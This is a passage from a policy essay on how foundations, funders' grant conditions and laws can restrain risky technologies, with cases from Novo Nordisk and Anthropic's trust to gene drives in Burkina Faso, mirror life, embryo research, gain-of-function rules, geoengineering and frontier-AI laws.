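Thomsen's work with Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, is more directly useful for designing a trust. They found that companies tended to do better when the foundation kept some distance from them, for example by having fewer directors who sat on both boards. The distance may not have caused the better performance, since good companies may need less supervision. But the finding does not support the OpenAI Foundation's arrangement, in which most directors serve on both boards.

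### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, a drug company, but has about 77% of the votes. In 2024 Novo Nordisk was the most valuable company in Europe, thanks to its drugs for diabetes and obesity. It then lost ground to Eli Lilly, an American rival. By October 2025 its share price had fallen by more than half and it had replaced its chief executive.

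The foundation wanted a faster and more thorough change of directors than Novo Nordisk's board would accept. On October 21, 2025, the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced that they would leave. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on November 14. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company for sixteen years, also became the company's chair.

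The foundation went from an open disagreement to a new board in 24 days. It had enough votes to win alone, so the old directors had little reason to fight. It also had an investment company with its own professional staff, and a chair who understood the business without relying on its managers. Anthropic's trustees could try something similar, but they can freely replace only three directors, one short of a majority.

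Some investors thought the foundation had too much power, and Sørensen's two jobs reduced the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found helpful. The foundation was trying to make the company more successful, so its public and financial aims aligned. Nobody knows whether it would have acted as quickly to slow down a highly profitable company. The case shows that a foundation can use its control of a board, but Anthropic's trust has not yet done so in an open dispute.

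### Promising the profits in advance

An AI company can also promise to share its profits without giving anyone control of its board. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that companies commit to donating part of any enormous profits for the good of humanity, and that they do so before they have any serious prospect of earning them. The clause applies to the whole company's profits, whereas OpenAI's old profit cap limited what each investor could earn.

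The payment works like an income tax, with brackets that depend on the size of the world economy. Let *P* be the company's annual profit and *G* the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company pays:

- nothing on profit up to 0.1% of *G*
- 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of *G*
- 20% of any profit between 1% and 10% of *G*
- 50% of any profit above 10% of *G*

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion.

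| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Last $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total: $5 trillion | | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away slightly less than 10% of its profit. It keeps at least half of each extra dollar it earns, before tax, so it never gains by earning less.

Such a promise is cheap if a company makes it early enough. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, after discounting for the long wait, if the company had a 1% chance of reaching that profit and then paid the same amount every year. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They think American courts would allow the promise, because judges assess a company's decision by what its directors knew at the time. For example, Facebook's 2005 share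 options for Mark Zuckerberg eventually brought him over $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay when the company was small.

The low initial cost also makes the promise less reliable, because a company that signs when a windfall is unlikely will have much more reason to back out once the windfall arrives. It could move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or use accounting rules to report them later. It could also spend the money. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, almost all for computing, according to Zinner. A company can spend on that scale in good faith and still have little profit to share.

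A carefully drafted contract could close some of these gaps by covering subsidiaries, giving auditors access to the accounts and naming a charity with the right to sue. But the charity would be suing a company with an annual profit larger than most countries' economies, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a clause alone probably can't stop a company from deliberately breaking its promise. A promise backed by shares is easier to enforce because the charity already owns the shares and doesn't have to ask the company for its money.

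Critics say governments should tax such profits instead, since they have inspectors and elected legislators. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation might be better overall, but they argue that a company can sign a windfall clause without waiting for a political majority, and that the clause could send money to people in other countries, which few taxes do. With either approach, payments would begin only after the profits arrived. A windfall clause could help people who lost their jobs to AI, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

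### Control that doesn't need permission

Power over a board works best when its holder can use it without help from the people it restrains. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could call a vote and win it. Anthropic's trustees can't be sure of a majority unless the nominating committee or the employees agree, and they rely on managers to tell them when something is wrong.

Some of this would be easy to change. loops wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which would settle the argument over who can abolish the trust. The trustees could hire their own technical staff and fill empty board seats within a fixed time. They could also agree not to work for Anthropic for several years after leaving the trust. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and the trustees could ask to get the evaluators' warnings directly.

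It is less obvious that the trustees should be able to fill all four seats without anyone's approval. They might then stop a reckless launch that the founders and employees wanted, but they could also make a serious mistake, and the public couldn't vote them out. A compromise would let their appointments take effect immediately and have an independent body review them later, so that the company couldn't leave a seat empty during a dispute.

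Even complete control of the board might not be enough to govern an AI company, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Altman. AI researchers can leave for a rival, whereas Novo Nordisk kept its factories and patents when its board changed. An AI company's trustees would have to earn the support of its staff before a dispute began.

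## Conditions that funders attach to risky research

A foundation that gives a university a grant can write conditions into the grant agreement, the contract that sets out what the money is for, and stop paying if the researchers break them. It has this power even though it owns no shares in the university and appoints none of its directors.

### What a grant agreement can require

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, offers suggestions for funders of biology in its *Bio Funders Compact* (2024). Reviewers would compare a risky proposal with safer ways of answering the same question, and with not funding it. Researchers would have to report accidents, near misses and any change of plan that brought new risks. The funder could inspect the laboratory, review the researchers' public data and papers, and end the grant after a serious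 violation.

The table covers these conditions and some others.

| Condition | Who checks | What the funder can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before the award | The funder's reviewers, relying mostly on what the applicant tells them | Refuse the grant, or cancel it if the applicant hid something |
| Staged payments | The funder's staff, at each stage | Withhold the next payment |
| Safety review | The university's safety committee, and inspectors if the agreement lets them in | Suspend or end the grant |
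| Publication and access terms | The funder, which reads drafts and asks who can use the results | Withhold money or go to court, but nobody can recall a published method |
| Community consent | Usually the research team itself, unless the funder pays an independent observer | Refuse to pay for the release |
| Duty to stop | The funder or an independent safety panel | Stop paying, or ask a court to order a halt |

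Suppose the shipowner who wants to end malaria pays her laboratory $20 million in four equal instalments, the last due just before it releases her gene drive. At the start she can withhold all $20 million, but the laboratory has no dangerous mosquitoes yet. By the time it has a cage full of them, she has only the last $5 million left to withhold. She could hold back most of the money until the end, but the laboratory might then be unable to pay its staff.

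People who live near the release site usually can't enforce the agreement, because they aren't parties to it. The shipowner could give them that right in writing, but few funders want to expose their own projects to lawsuits.

### A compact with three signatories

NTI launched its compact in June 2024 with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines. Signatories promise to review proposals for safety and security, check on researchers afterwards, write a plan for this work and put someone in charge of it, and share what they learn. The inspections and contract terms are only examples of how to keep these promises, and the compact contains no penalty for a funder that breaks them.

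More than two years later, NTI's web page for the project, *International Bio Funders Compact*, still listed only CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. NTI says the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) attended a meeting about the compact in October 2024, but neither was on the list. They may have good review processes of their own, though NTI says that private funders often have few or no safeguards against misuse.

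The list doesn't seem to be short because of the work involved. NTI's *Integrating Biosafety & Biosecurity into Funding Decisions* describes a quick screening that picks out higher-risk proposals, so that only those need a detailed assessment. A funder of cancer research could probably clear most of its applications at that stage.

### Principles for gene drives

A mosquito with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Let *p* be the share of gene copies in a population that lack the drive. If the drive works perfectly and doesn't harm the mosquitoes, that share falls to *p*² in the next generation, because an offspring lacks the drive only if both parents pass on a copy without it. A drive that starts in 1% of the copies would be in about 92% of them after eight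 generations, while an ordinary gene would stay at around 1%.

Gene drives don't work perfectly, but a small release could still change a whole species. In 2017 a group led by the philosopher Claudia Emerson published five principles for organizations that fund or support gene drive research. Boëte (2018) lists them in *Gene Drive and Trust in Science* as good science for the public benefit, safety and good governance, transparency, thoughtful engagement with the people affected, and training and education. Boëte counted 13 organizations that had committed to them, including the Gates Foundation. A later review, listed in GeneConvene's *Guiding Principles*, gives the number as 16.

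Engagement is weaker than consent, and the principles set no penalty for anyone who ignores them. Emerson wanted to guide the research rather than end it. In McMaster University's *McMaster philosopher leads the creation of principles to guide genetic modification*, she calls a ban "a terrible idea" because scientists need to find out more.

### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium that began in 2012, wants to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. It says its core funding comes from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, with Imperial College London as the lead grantee. It worked with a national research institute in Burkina Faso.

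The consortium started with mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. After a first release in 2019, it planned to release males that father almost only sons. Only females bite, so fewer daughters would eventually mean fewer bites. Without a drive, the genetic change should gradually disappear from the wild population.

The national biosafety agency approved the second release on July 11, 2025, and the environmental agency approved it four days later, after reviewing an independent impact assessment. A health research ethics committee also approved it, and Target Malaria says the communities at the field sites agreed to the work.

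Critics had long thought this kind of local agreement too narrow. Moloo (2018) argued that the consent of "only a handful of local residents" was not enough for a technology with such far-reaching effects, and that these early experiments would set a precedent for other countries. This is a strong objection to releasing a gene drive, which could cross borders. It is a weaker objection to releasing mosquitoes without a gene drive, since most of their effects should stay near the village. But Target Malaria's long-term aim was a gene drive, so people elsewhere had reason to want a say early.

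On August 11 the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. A week later police raided the institute. Scientists there called the raid "brutal, humiliating" (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*). Police sealed the laboratories and searched people in case they had mosquitoes in their pockets. On August 22 the research ministry announced that it had ended the project nationwide. The institute's scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and the government sprayed the village with insecticide.

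Semafor reported that the government's statement gave no clear reasons. According to Kupferschmidt, the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research. Ali Tapsoba, who speaks for a coalition against the project, told AFP that the technology was highly controversial and that the country should "prioritize safe alternatives" (*Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign*, 2025).

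Target Malaria replied that it had followed national law since 2012 and had the permits it needed. The ministry that closed the project also oversees the biosafety agency, which had approved it six weeks earlier. AFP also reported that social media accounts linked to the government had spread disinformation about the project, and that the military government had withdrawn the licences of 21 foreign or foreign-funded organizations that June and July. The timing suggests that politics mattered at least as much as concern about the mosquitoes. Still, Tapsoba's concerns were about the technology itself, and some people in Burkina Faso may well have shared them.

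Target Malaria accepted the government's decision to halt its work and said it respected the sovereignty of every country where it works. The grant conditions didn't cause the halt, since funders could only withhold money, while the government could use police to enforce its decision. But the work could still be stopped because the consortium had started with mosquitoes that could not spread their modification indefinitely. If it had released a gene drive, insecticide might not have been enough to stop the spread.

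The halt also set back research on a disease that caused an estimated 8.1 million cases and 16,146 deaths in Burkina Faso in 2023. Reported cases fell by 32% between 2024 and 2025, and recorded deaths fell from about 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). These declines give some support to Tapsoba's preference for other methods. But the halted study could not have lowered the figures so soon even if it had continued, and nobody knows how many lives a gene drive might save later.

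Other countries are still pursuing gene drives. The halt in Burkina Faso disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda (Nakkazi, 2025, *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research*). In Tanzania, researchers are working on mosquitoes that can't carry the malaria parasite (allAfrica, 2026, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*). If one of Burkina Faso's neighbours approved a gene drive release, the mosquitoes could cross the border regardless of what Burkina Faso had decided. A funder could require the consent of the whole region before paying for a release, but the 2017 principles don't require this.

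### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but life overwhelmingly uses only one. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

Immune systems might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, and viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might be unable to attack them. If the bacteria escaped, they could infect people, animals and plants, and might be impossible to remove from the environment.

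Scientists warned of the dangers of mirror cells in 1992, but public funders later treated the cells as an interesting challenge. Tom Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to build and "safely deploy" them. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

That same year Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a pioneer of gene drives, to study biological dangers, including mirror life. Someone in its biosecurity group had suggested the topic, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. A private funder was therefore supporting scrutiny of mirror life while governments funded its development. In 2024 the Sloan Foundation, another private funder, supported discussions among scientists about the threat.

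In December 2024 an international group published a 299-page report on the risks of mirror life. The group asked funders to commit to not supporting such research and scientists to pause it, according to AAI (2025), the news service of an association of immunologists. It concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of its members had once hoped to create them, according to JCVI, a genetics institute whose scientists took part. Because these members gave up that goal, their warning is more credible than one from long-standing opponents of the field.

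Several American funders have said they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the work they fund must not help create it. Renaissance Philanthropy published its refusal in November 2025. The UK's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had adopted one.

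People disagree most about research that stops short of creating a mirror organism. Drugs made from mirror molecules could last longer because the body breaks them down more slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, might make these drugs easier to produce, but would also be a big step towards mirror life. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one. He could accept its use outside cells if researchers never put it into a living organism. A funder could make that a condition of a grant, but the condition would bind only that funder's grantees.

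The essay *Mirror Life* objects that earlier scares about genetic engineering led to calls for bans, but the predicted disasters never came. It warns that a broad ban would stop useful work on mirror molecules because of a speculative fear. This is a good argument against banning all mirror chemistry, but a weaker one against the narrow promise Fady wants, which rules out only research that leads directly to mirror life. Earlier precautions may also be one reason the disasters never came.

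Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Fady's organization has listed experiments that could test this without helping anyone create mirror life. Funders can pay for these experiments while refusing to fund work toward creating it.

### Grants for AI in poorer countries

Funders of AI could set conditions too, especially where governments have few rules. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, estimate that $350 million to $600 million a year goes to AI for development, such as systems that advise farmers or help to allocate welfare. Most of it comes from about a dozen institutions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. Major donors ask applicants to show that they have thought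 about responsible AI, which is much easier than letting an outsider test the system.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which sells such evaluations, so they would benefit if funders required them. But their audits show why publication terms matter. In 2021 the Inter-American Development Bank published their audit of a Brazilian system that predicts which hospital patients will get worse. The audit found that the system tended to underestimate the danger to younger women. The year before, Eticas had delivered a more alarming report on a Latin American government's system for scoring 3.9 million children by risk, and nobody ever released it.

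The children's system scored an impressive 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it ranked children by risk. By the audit's figures, it would flag about 500 of every 10,000 children. The authorities would go on to separate about 30 of the 10,000 from their families, and the system would miss about 8 of those 30. It also gave risk scores to 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had not trained or tested it on anyone that age. An international institution had paid for the system and asked for the audit, but no contract guaranteed that the public would see the results.

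Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to secure publication of evaluations in the contract, before anyone knows what they will find. They also want each project's budget to pay for evaluation, with more evaluation required for systems that have more power over people. Such rules can work when funders tie them to payment. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that more than 80% of researchers complied with rules on making papers freely available once enforcement was linked to grant payments.

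In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility, which includes grants, technical support and free use of Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the partnership's ambition but worry that many public services will come to depend on a model that one company both supplies and helps to evaluate. A company that provides both the money and the technology has little reason to look for faults in the technology, so independent testing would be especially useful here.

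### When a refused applicant can go elsewhere

Conditions work best when a project needs a lot of money and few people would pay for it. Mirror bacteria fit this description well. According to JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, creating them would take large investments over a decade or more, and the scientists can think of no beneficial use for them. If the main research funders refused, a team would struggle to find the money elsewhere, except perhaps from a government that wanted a weapon.

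Individual steps cost less than the whole project and often have other uses. An investor in a company that makes mirror drugs might pay for the ribosome that a foundation had refused to fund. ImpactAlpha's *With oversight lagging, biotech VCs must lead on safety* urges such investors to review biological risks early, but those who refuse a deal can lose it to a competitor. A cheap experiment needs only one willing funder, even if all others refuse, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The team that recreated horsepox needed funding only from a small drug company.

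A donor's refusal to fund an AI system for development also matters less than the small number of donors suggests, because governments fund AI too. Brazil alone plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI between 2024 and 2028, or some $850 million a year, more than all the development funders combined. A company that dislikes a donor's conditions can try to avoid them by selling its system directly to a government, unless the law requires an evaluation regardless of who pays.

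NTI suggests that funders share records of the proposals they have turned down, which would make it harder for an applicant to hide a refusal. The records would need protection, because a list of rejected experiments could give someone dangerous ideas.

If an applicant is likely to find money elsewhere, a funder may do more good by funding the project with conditions than by refusing. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if funded without conditions and a 5% chance with them. If a refusal stops the project one time in five, refusing leaves an 8% risk, so funding it with conditions is safer. If a refusal stops it four times in five, the risk after refusing is 2%, so refusing is safer. Funders who want to support a project will easily believe that someone else would have paid for it, so they should ask for evidence, such as a written offer from another funder.

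## Rules that apply whoever pays

Researchers who dislike one funder's conditions can look for another funder, but they can't escape a law that covers everyone. Many American controls on risky research are only conditions on government grants, and the main penalty for breaking them is losing the money. A university with federal grants often has to follow these rules in all its laboratories, even for work that a private donor pays for, but a company with no federal money can ignore them.

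Suppose a university gets $100 million a year in federal money for biology. Under current policy, it could lose its eligibility for up to five years, and with it up to $500 million. A start-up funded entirely by one rich backer would lose no money under the same policy.

### Genetic engineering in the 1970s

The gap goes back to the precautions that biologists agreed on at Asilomar in 1975 for combining DNA from different organisms. The following year, NIH (1976) issued guidelines that bound its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and said it expected others to adopt them. Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies did so and most companies chose to comply.

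Critics noticed immediately that private laboratories could opt out of the guidelines. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Stanford University, which had applied for a patent on the basic technique, proposed licensing the patent only to companies that followed the guidelines. But Stanford's patent manager conceded that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists.

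Congress considered several bills to regulate private work, including one in 1980 that would have made private laboratories tell the government what they were doing. None became law. Some states and cities passed their own rules, and in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, applied the guidelines to every laboratory in the city.

Laboratories covered by the guidelines didn't always follow them. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, whose team was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team discovered the breach on February 4 but kept working with the resulting clones before destroying them.

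The early fears turned out to be exaggerated. By 1981 NIH had exempted research using the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of experiments relied on. An agency can usually relax its guidelines faster than Congress can amend a law, so the failure of the bills may have saved scientists some pointless restrictions. But nobody could be sure in 1976 that the fears were exaggerated, and the next new technology might be as dangerous as people fear.

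### Embryo research without federal money

The government withheld money from human embryo research because many citizens had moral objections. From 1975 an ethics board had to review any federal grant for research on in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body. The board lapsed in 1980, so nobody could approve a grant. Since 1996 Congress has barred the federal health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos.

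Private money paid for IVF and embryonic stem cell research that the federal government would not fund. The first American IVF baby was born in 1981 at a clinic that relied on patients' fees and private gifts. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. The biotechnology company Geron helped pay for his research, and he worked in a separate laboratory to avoid using federal equipment. After President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing stem cell lines in 2001, private donors helped Douglas Melton of Harvard create 17 more, which he shared with other scientists.

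Many families have children through IVF because private funders and patients didn't wait for the government. The downside was that American IVF developed with little national oversight. In Britain, a 1990 law made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence, whether the work was publicly or privately funded. British embryo research continued under that law, so regulating all funders doesn't have to stop the research.

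There is a reasonable case for leaving the gap open when people disagree about whether research is moral. Taxpayers who object to embryo research don't have to pay for it, and people who approve of it can fund it privately. This compromise fails for research on a virus that could cause a pandemic, because people who refused to fund the work could still be infected.

Some investors now want to go further and edit embryos' genes, which would also alter the genes of later generations. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether this could safely prevent inherited disease. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, has a similar aim. Supporters say editing could help the few couples who can't have a healthy child by screening their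 embryos. Critics say it can cause unintended changes, and that companies may move from preventing disease to selling desirable traits.

Grant conditions once supplied most of the oversight in this area. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that NIH's DNA committee began reviewing early proposals to transfer genes into people in the 1980s, by which time the laboratory research had proved generally safe. A newer restriction also binds private companies. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and no such trial can legally begin without the agency's review. Private laboratories in many states can still edit embryos that they don't implant, and a company could move abroad to attempt a pregnancy.

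### Dangerous biology since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters a germ in ways that could make it more harmful or help it spread. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also called for a strategy within 180 days to track and limit such research done without federal money. Previous policies had not covered private work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

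More than eight months after the November 1, 2025 deadline, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) left private research to a working group that would "explore" what to do. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law.

The July 2026 policy bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, including any attempt to create mirror organisms. Each year, institutions that receive federal money for biology must also report their risky work that others fund. Those without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though refusing may hurt their chances of a federal grant later. A private company could therefore still try to build mirror bacteria or recreate an extinct virus, unless another law prohibited it. One federal programme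 binds everyone who handles listed germs and toxins, such as anthrax, but a newly invented organism may not be on the list.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a different complaint from the main American society for microbiologists, which fears that the policy's broad definitions will block work needed to respond to outbreaks. The policy does allow the development of essential medical products. If the definitions are too broad, private funders could keep some valuable research going, but applying the same definitions to everyone would stop that research too.

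The government's rules for synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist suppliers, leave the same gap, because private laboratories can still buy from anyone. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded biologists will have to buy from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the order. Desktop machines that print DNA will have to block jobs that fail a check. The rules came out in November 2026, 15 months late, and take full effect in October 2027.

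That puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, since a competitor can skip the checks and charge less. Large American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market, and both houses of Congress have bills. NTI wants the bills to cover every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal money. A rule for suppliers would be easier to enforce than a rule for laboratories, because there are far fewer suppliers than customers.

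NIH is also replacing its 1970s guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover research with all kinds of biohazards, not just altered DNA. But the new policy would still be a condition of NIH grants and apply only to institutions NIH supports (NIH, 2026).

### Private money for cooling the planet

The best-studied method of solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, imitates volcanoes. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulphur formed a haze in the upper atmosphere that cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius. Aircraft could release similar particles, but these fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the flights suddenly stopped, the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly. The particles could also change rainfall and damage the ozone layer.

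In theory, a few donors could afford to geoengineer the planet. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a modest programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year for its first 15 years, less than a quarter of what the Gates Foundation plans to spend each year. But the programme would need a new type of aircraft and about 60,000 flights a year by year 15. No donor could hide that many flights, and governments could close their airports to them. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate.

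Private funders are more likely to influence what researchers study and which tools governments can choose from. Harvard scientists in a programme partly funded by Bill Gates planned to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure what happened. In 2021 they arranged to test the balloon in northern Sweden without dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected to the lack of consultation and to the technology itself, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. Harvard gave up the experiment in 2024.

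Make Sunsets was much less cautious. In 2022 its co-founder Luke Iseman launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without official permission, and the company began selling "cooling credits" to people who wanted to offset their emissions. Mexico responded by announcing that it would ban such experiments. The physical effect of the balloons was negligible. At two kilograms each, it would take 500 million balloons to deliver a million tonnes, enough for perhaps a tenth of a degree of cooling. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company has 13 months of cash left.

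Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up, is developing its own reflective particles. It has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026).

Foundations have also become important. The Simons Foundation, which supports basic science, committed $50 million to research on solar geoengineering. Renaissance Philanthropy, which has refused to fund the creation of mirror life, organized a three-day meeting on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026. More than 250 people from six continents attended the closed-door meeting, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

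### Does private money fill a gap or force a decision?

Supporters of private funding argue that governments have neglected research they may urgently need. If a terrible heatwave led a government to start cooling the planet, it would be better to know the side effects beforehand. Donors also pay scientists in poorer countries to study the possible effects there, work that those countries' governments rarely fund.

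Hundreds of researchers have signed a call for a Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would stop funding the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments and refuse patents. The last two measures would restrict private companies too, whereas ending public funding alone would leave development to private funders.

Opponents fear that research will make the technology harder to refuse. Once trained staff, patents and working equipment exist, a government in a crisis may choose cooling because it is ready. People who would have rejected it ten years earlier may find the discussion is only about how much to use.

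This fear is more convincing for companies than for foundations. A foundation that pays for a study loses nothing if the study shows that cooling would be a mistake. If Stardust's investors hope to make ten times their $75 million from the particles, they need a buyer, and the most obvious one is a government that has decided to cool the planet.

Companies can also sell things that would be useful whatever governments decide. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, Kushnir and three co-authors (2026) argue that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. They may be right, but one of them, Amyad Spector, co-founded Stardust, so a government should also get advice on this from someone who doesn't sell particles.

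Public funding can avoid some of these problems. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on climate cooling, including small outdoor experiments. British taxpayers can question that choice through their elected representatives, though people in other countries can't. Private money best fills gaps in public funding when it pays for published research with methods anyone can check. It comes closest to pre-empting public decisions when it pays for a secret or patented product that its owner needs governments to use.

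### Who can stop a geoengineering project

A US law from 1971 requires anyone who tries to change the weather, including private companies, to report it to the federal government. The law doesn't give officials the power to refuse permission.

Some states have gone much further. In 2024 Tennessee banned releasing substances to change the weather or the amount of sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Florida made violations a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Many supporters of these bans falsely believe that aircraft are already secretly spraying chemicals on the public. The bans apply to everyone, but they could also stop a harmless experiment, and Florida's covers cloud seeding, an older technique for producing rain.

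A state ban can't protect people from particles released elsewhere, since winds in the upper atmosphere carry the particles around the world. International rules are weak. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed to discourage geoengineering except for small scientific studies, but the decision isn't binding and the United States isn't a member of the convention. A 1970s treaty bans using changes to the environment as a weapon, so it wouldn't cover a company trying to help.

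Governments may feel little urgency to agree on better rules. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that both states and companies increasingly see geoengineering as a source of strategic advantage, while regulation lags behind. A government that hopes to gain such an advantage from a company's particles has less reason to restrict them.

### AI laws and the source of the money

Frontier-AI laws cover developers of the most capable models, whether or not they receive government grants. Whether a developer has to comply depends on how much computing it used to train a model, its revenue, or both.

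| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistle-blowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, also above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
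| EU AI Act, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties usually starting at 10²⁵ calculations | Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it can also exempt a rich laboratory that sells nothing, because investment isn't revenue. Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If such a laboratory trained a model above California's computing threshold, it would still have to report critical incidents and publish some basic information when it released the model, but it wouldn't have to publish a full safety framework. The few rich funders most able to pay for such a laboratory are also the people whose power these rules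 might otherwise check.

The EU's threshold avoids this problem because it depends on computing. The EU's fines also suit companies of different sizes, since a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million and one with no turnover could still owe €15 million. But the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market, and it exempts some research. A developer could argue that the Act doesn't apply to a prototype like the one in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

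### What the state needs to know

Governments can require a licence, demand disclosure, make people pay for the harm they cause, or ban an activity. Each method depends on different information.

| Method | What the state needs to know | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Before the work starts, how to tell a safe project from a dangerous one | Officials lack the expertise, or rely on the applicant's |
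| Disclosure | Whom to ask, what to ask, and whether the answers are true | A complete report arrives, but nobody has the power to act on it |
| Liability | After the harm, who caused it and what it cost | Nobody can prove the cause, or the culprit can't pay |
| Ban | That the whole activity does more harm than good, and when someone is doing it | The ban stops useful work, or the work moves abroad |

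Liability would work badly for geoengineering. Suppose a region has a 10% chance of drought each year, and somebody's cooling programme raises it to 15%. The programme then causes one drought in three. A court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so farmers could lose every case. Even if they won, a company worth $75 million couldn't pay for a failed harvest across a large country.

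Licensing needs the most expertise in advance, and the people who have it often want the work to go ahead. According to Yi, the biologist Roy Curtiss warned at NIH's 1976 hearing that scientists who did DNA experiments might seem to have a vested interest in the guidelines they were writing. He suggested consulting a wider range of people.

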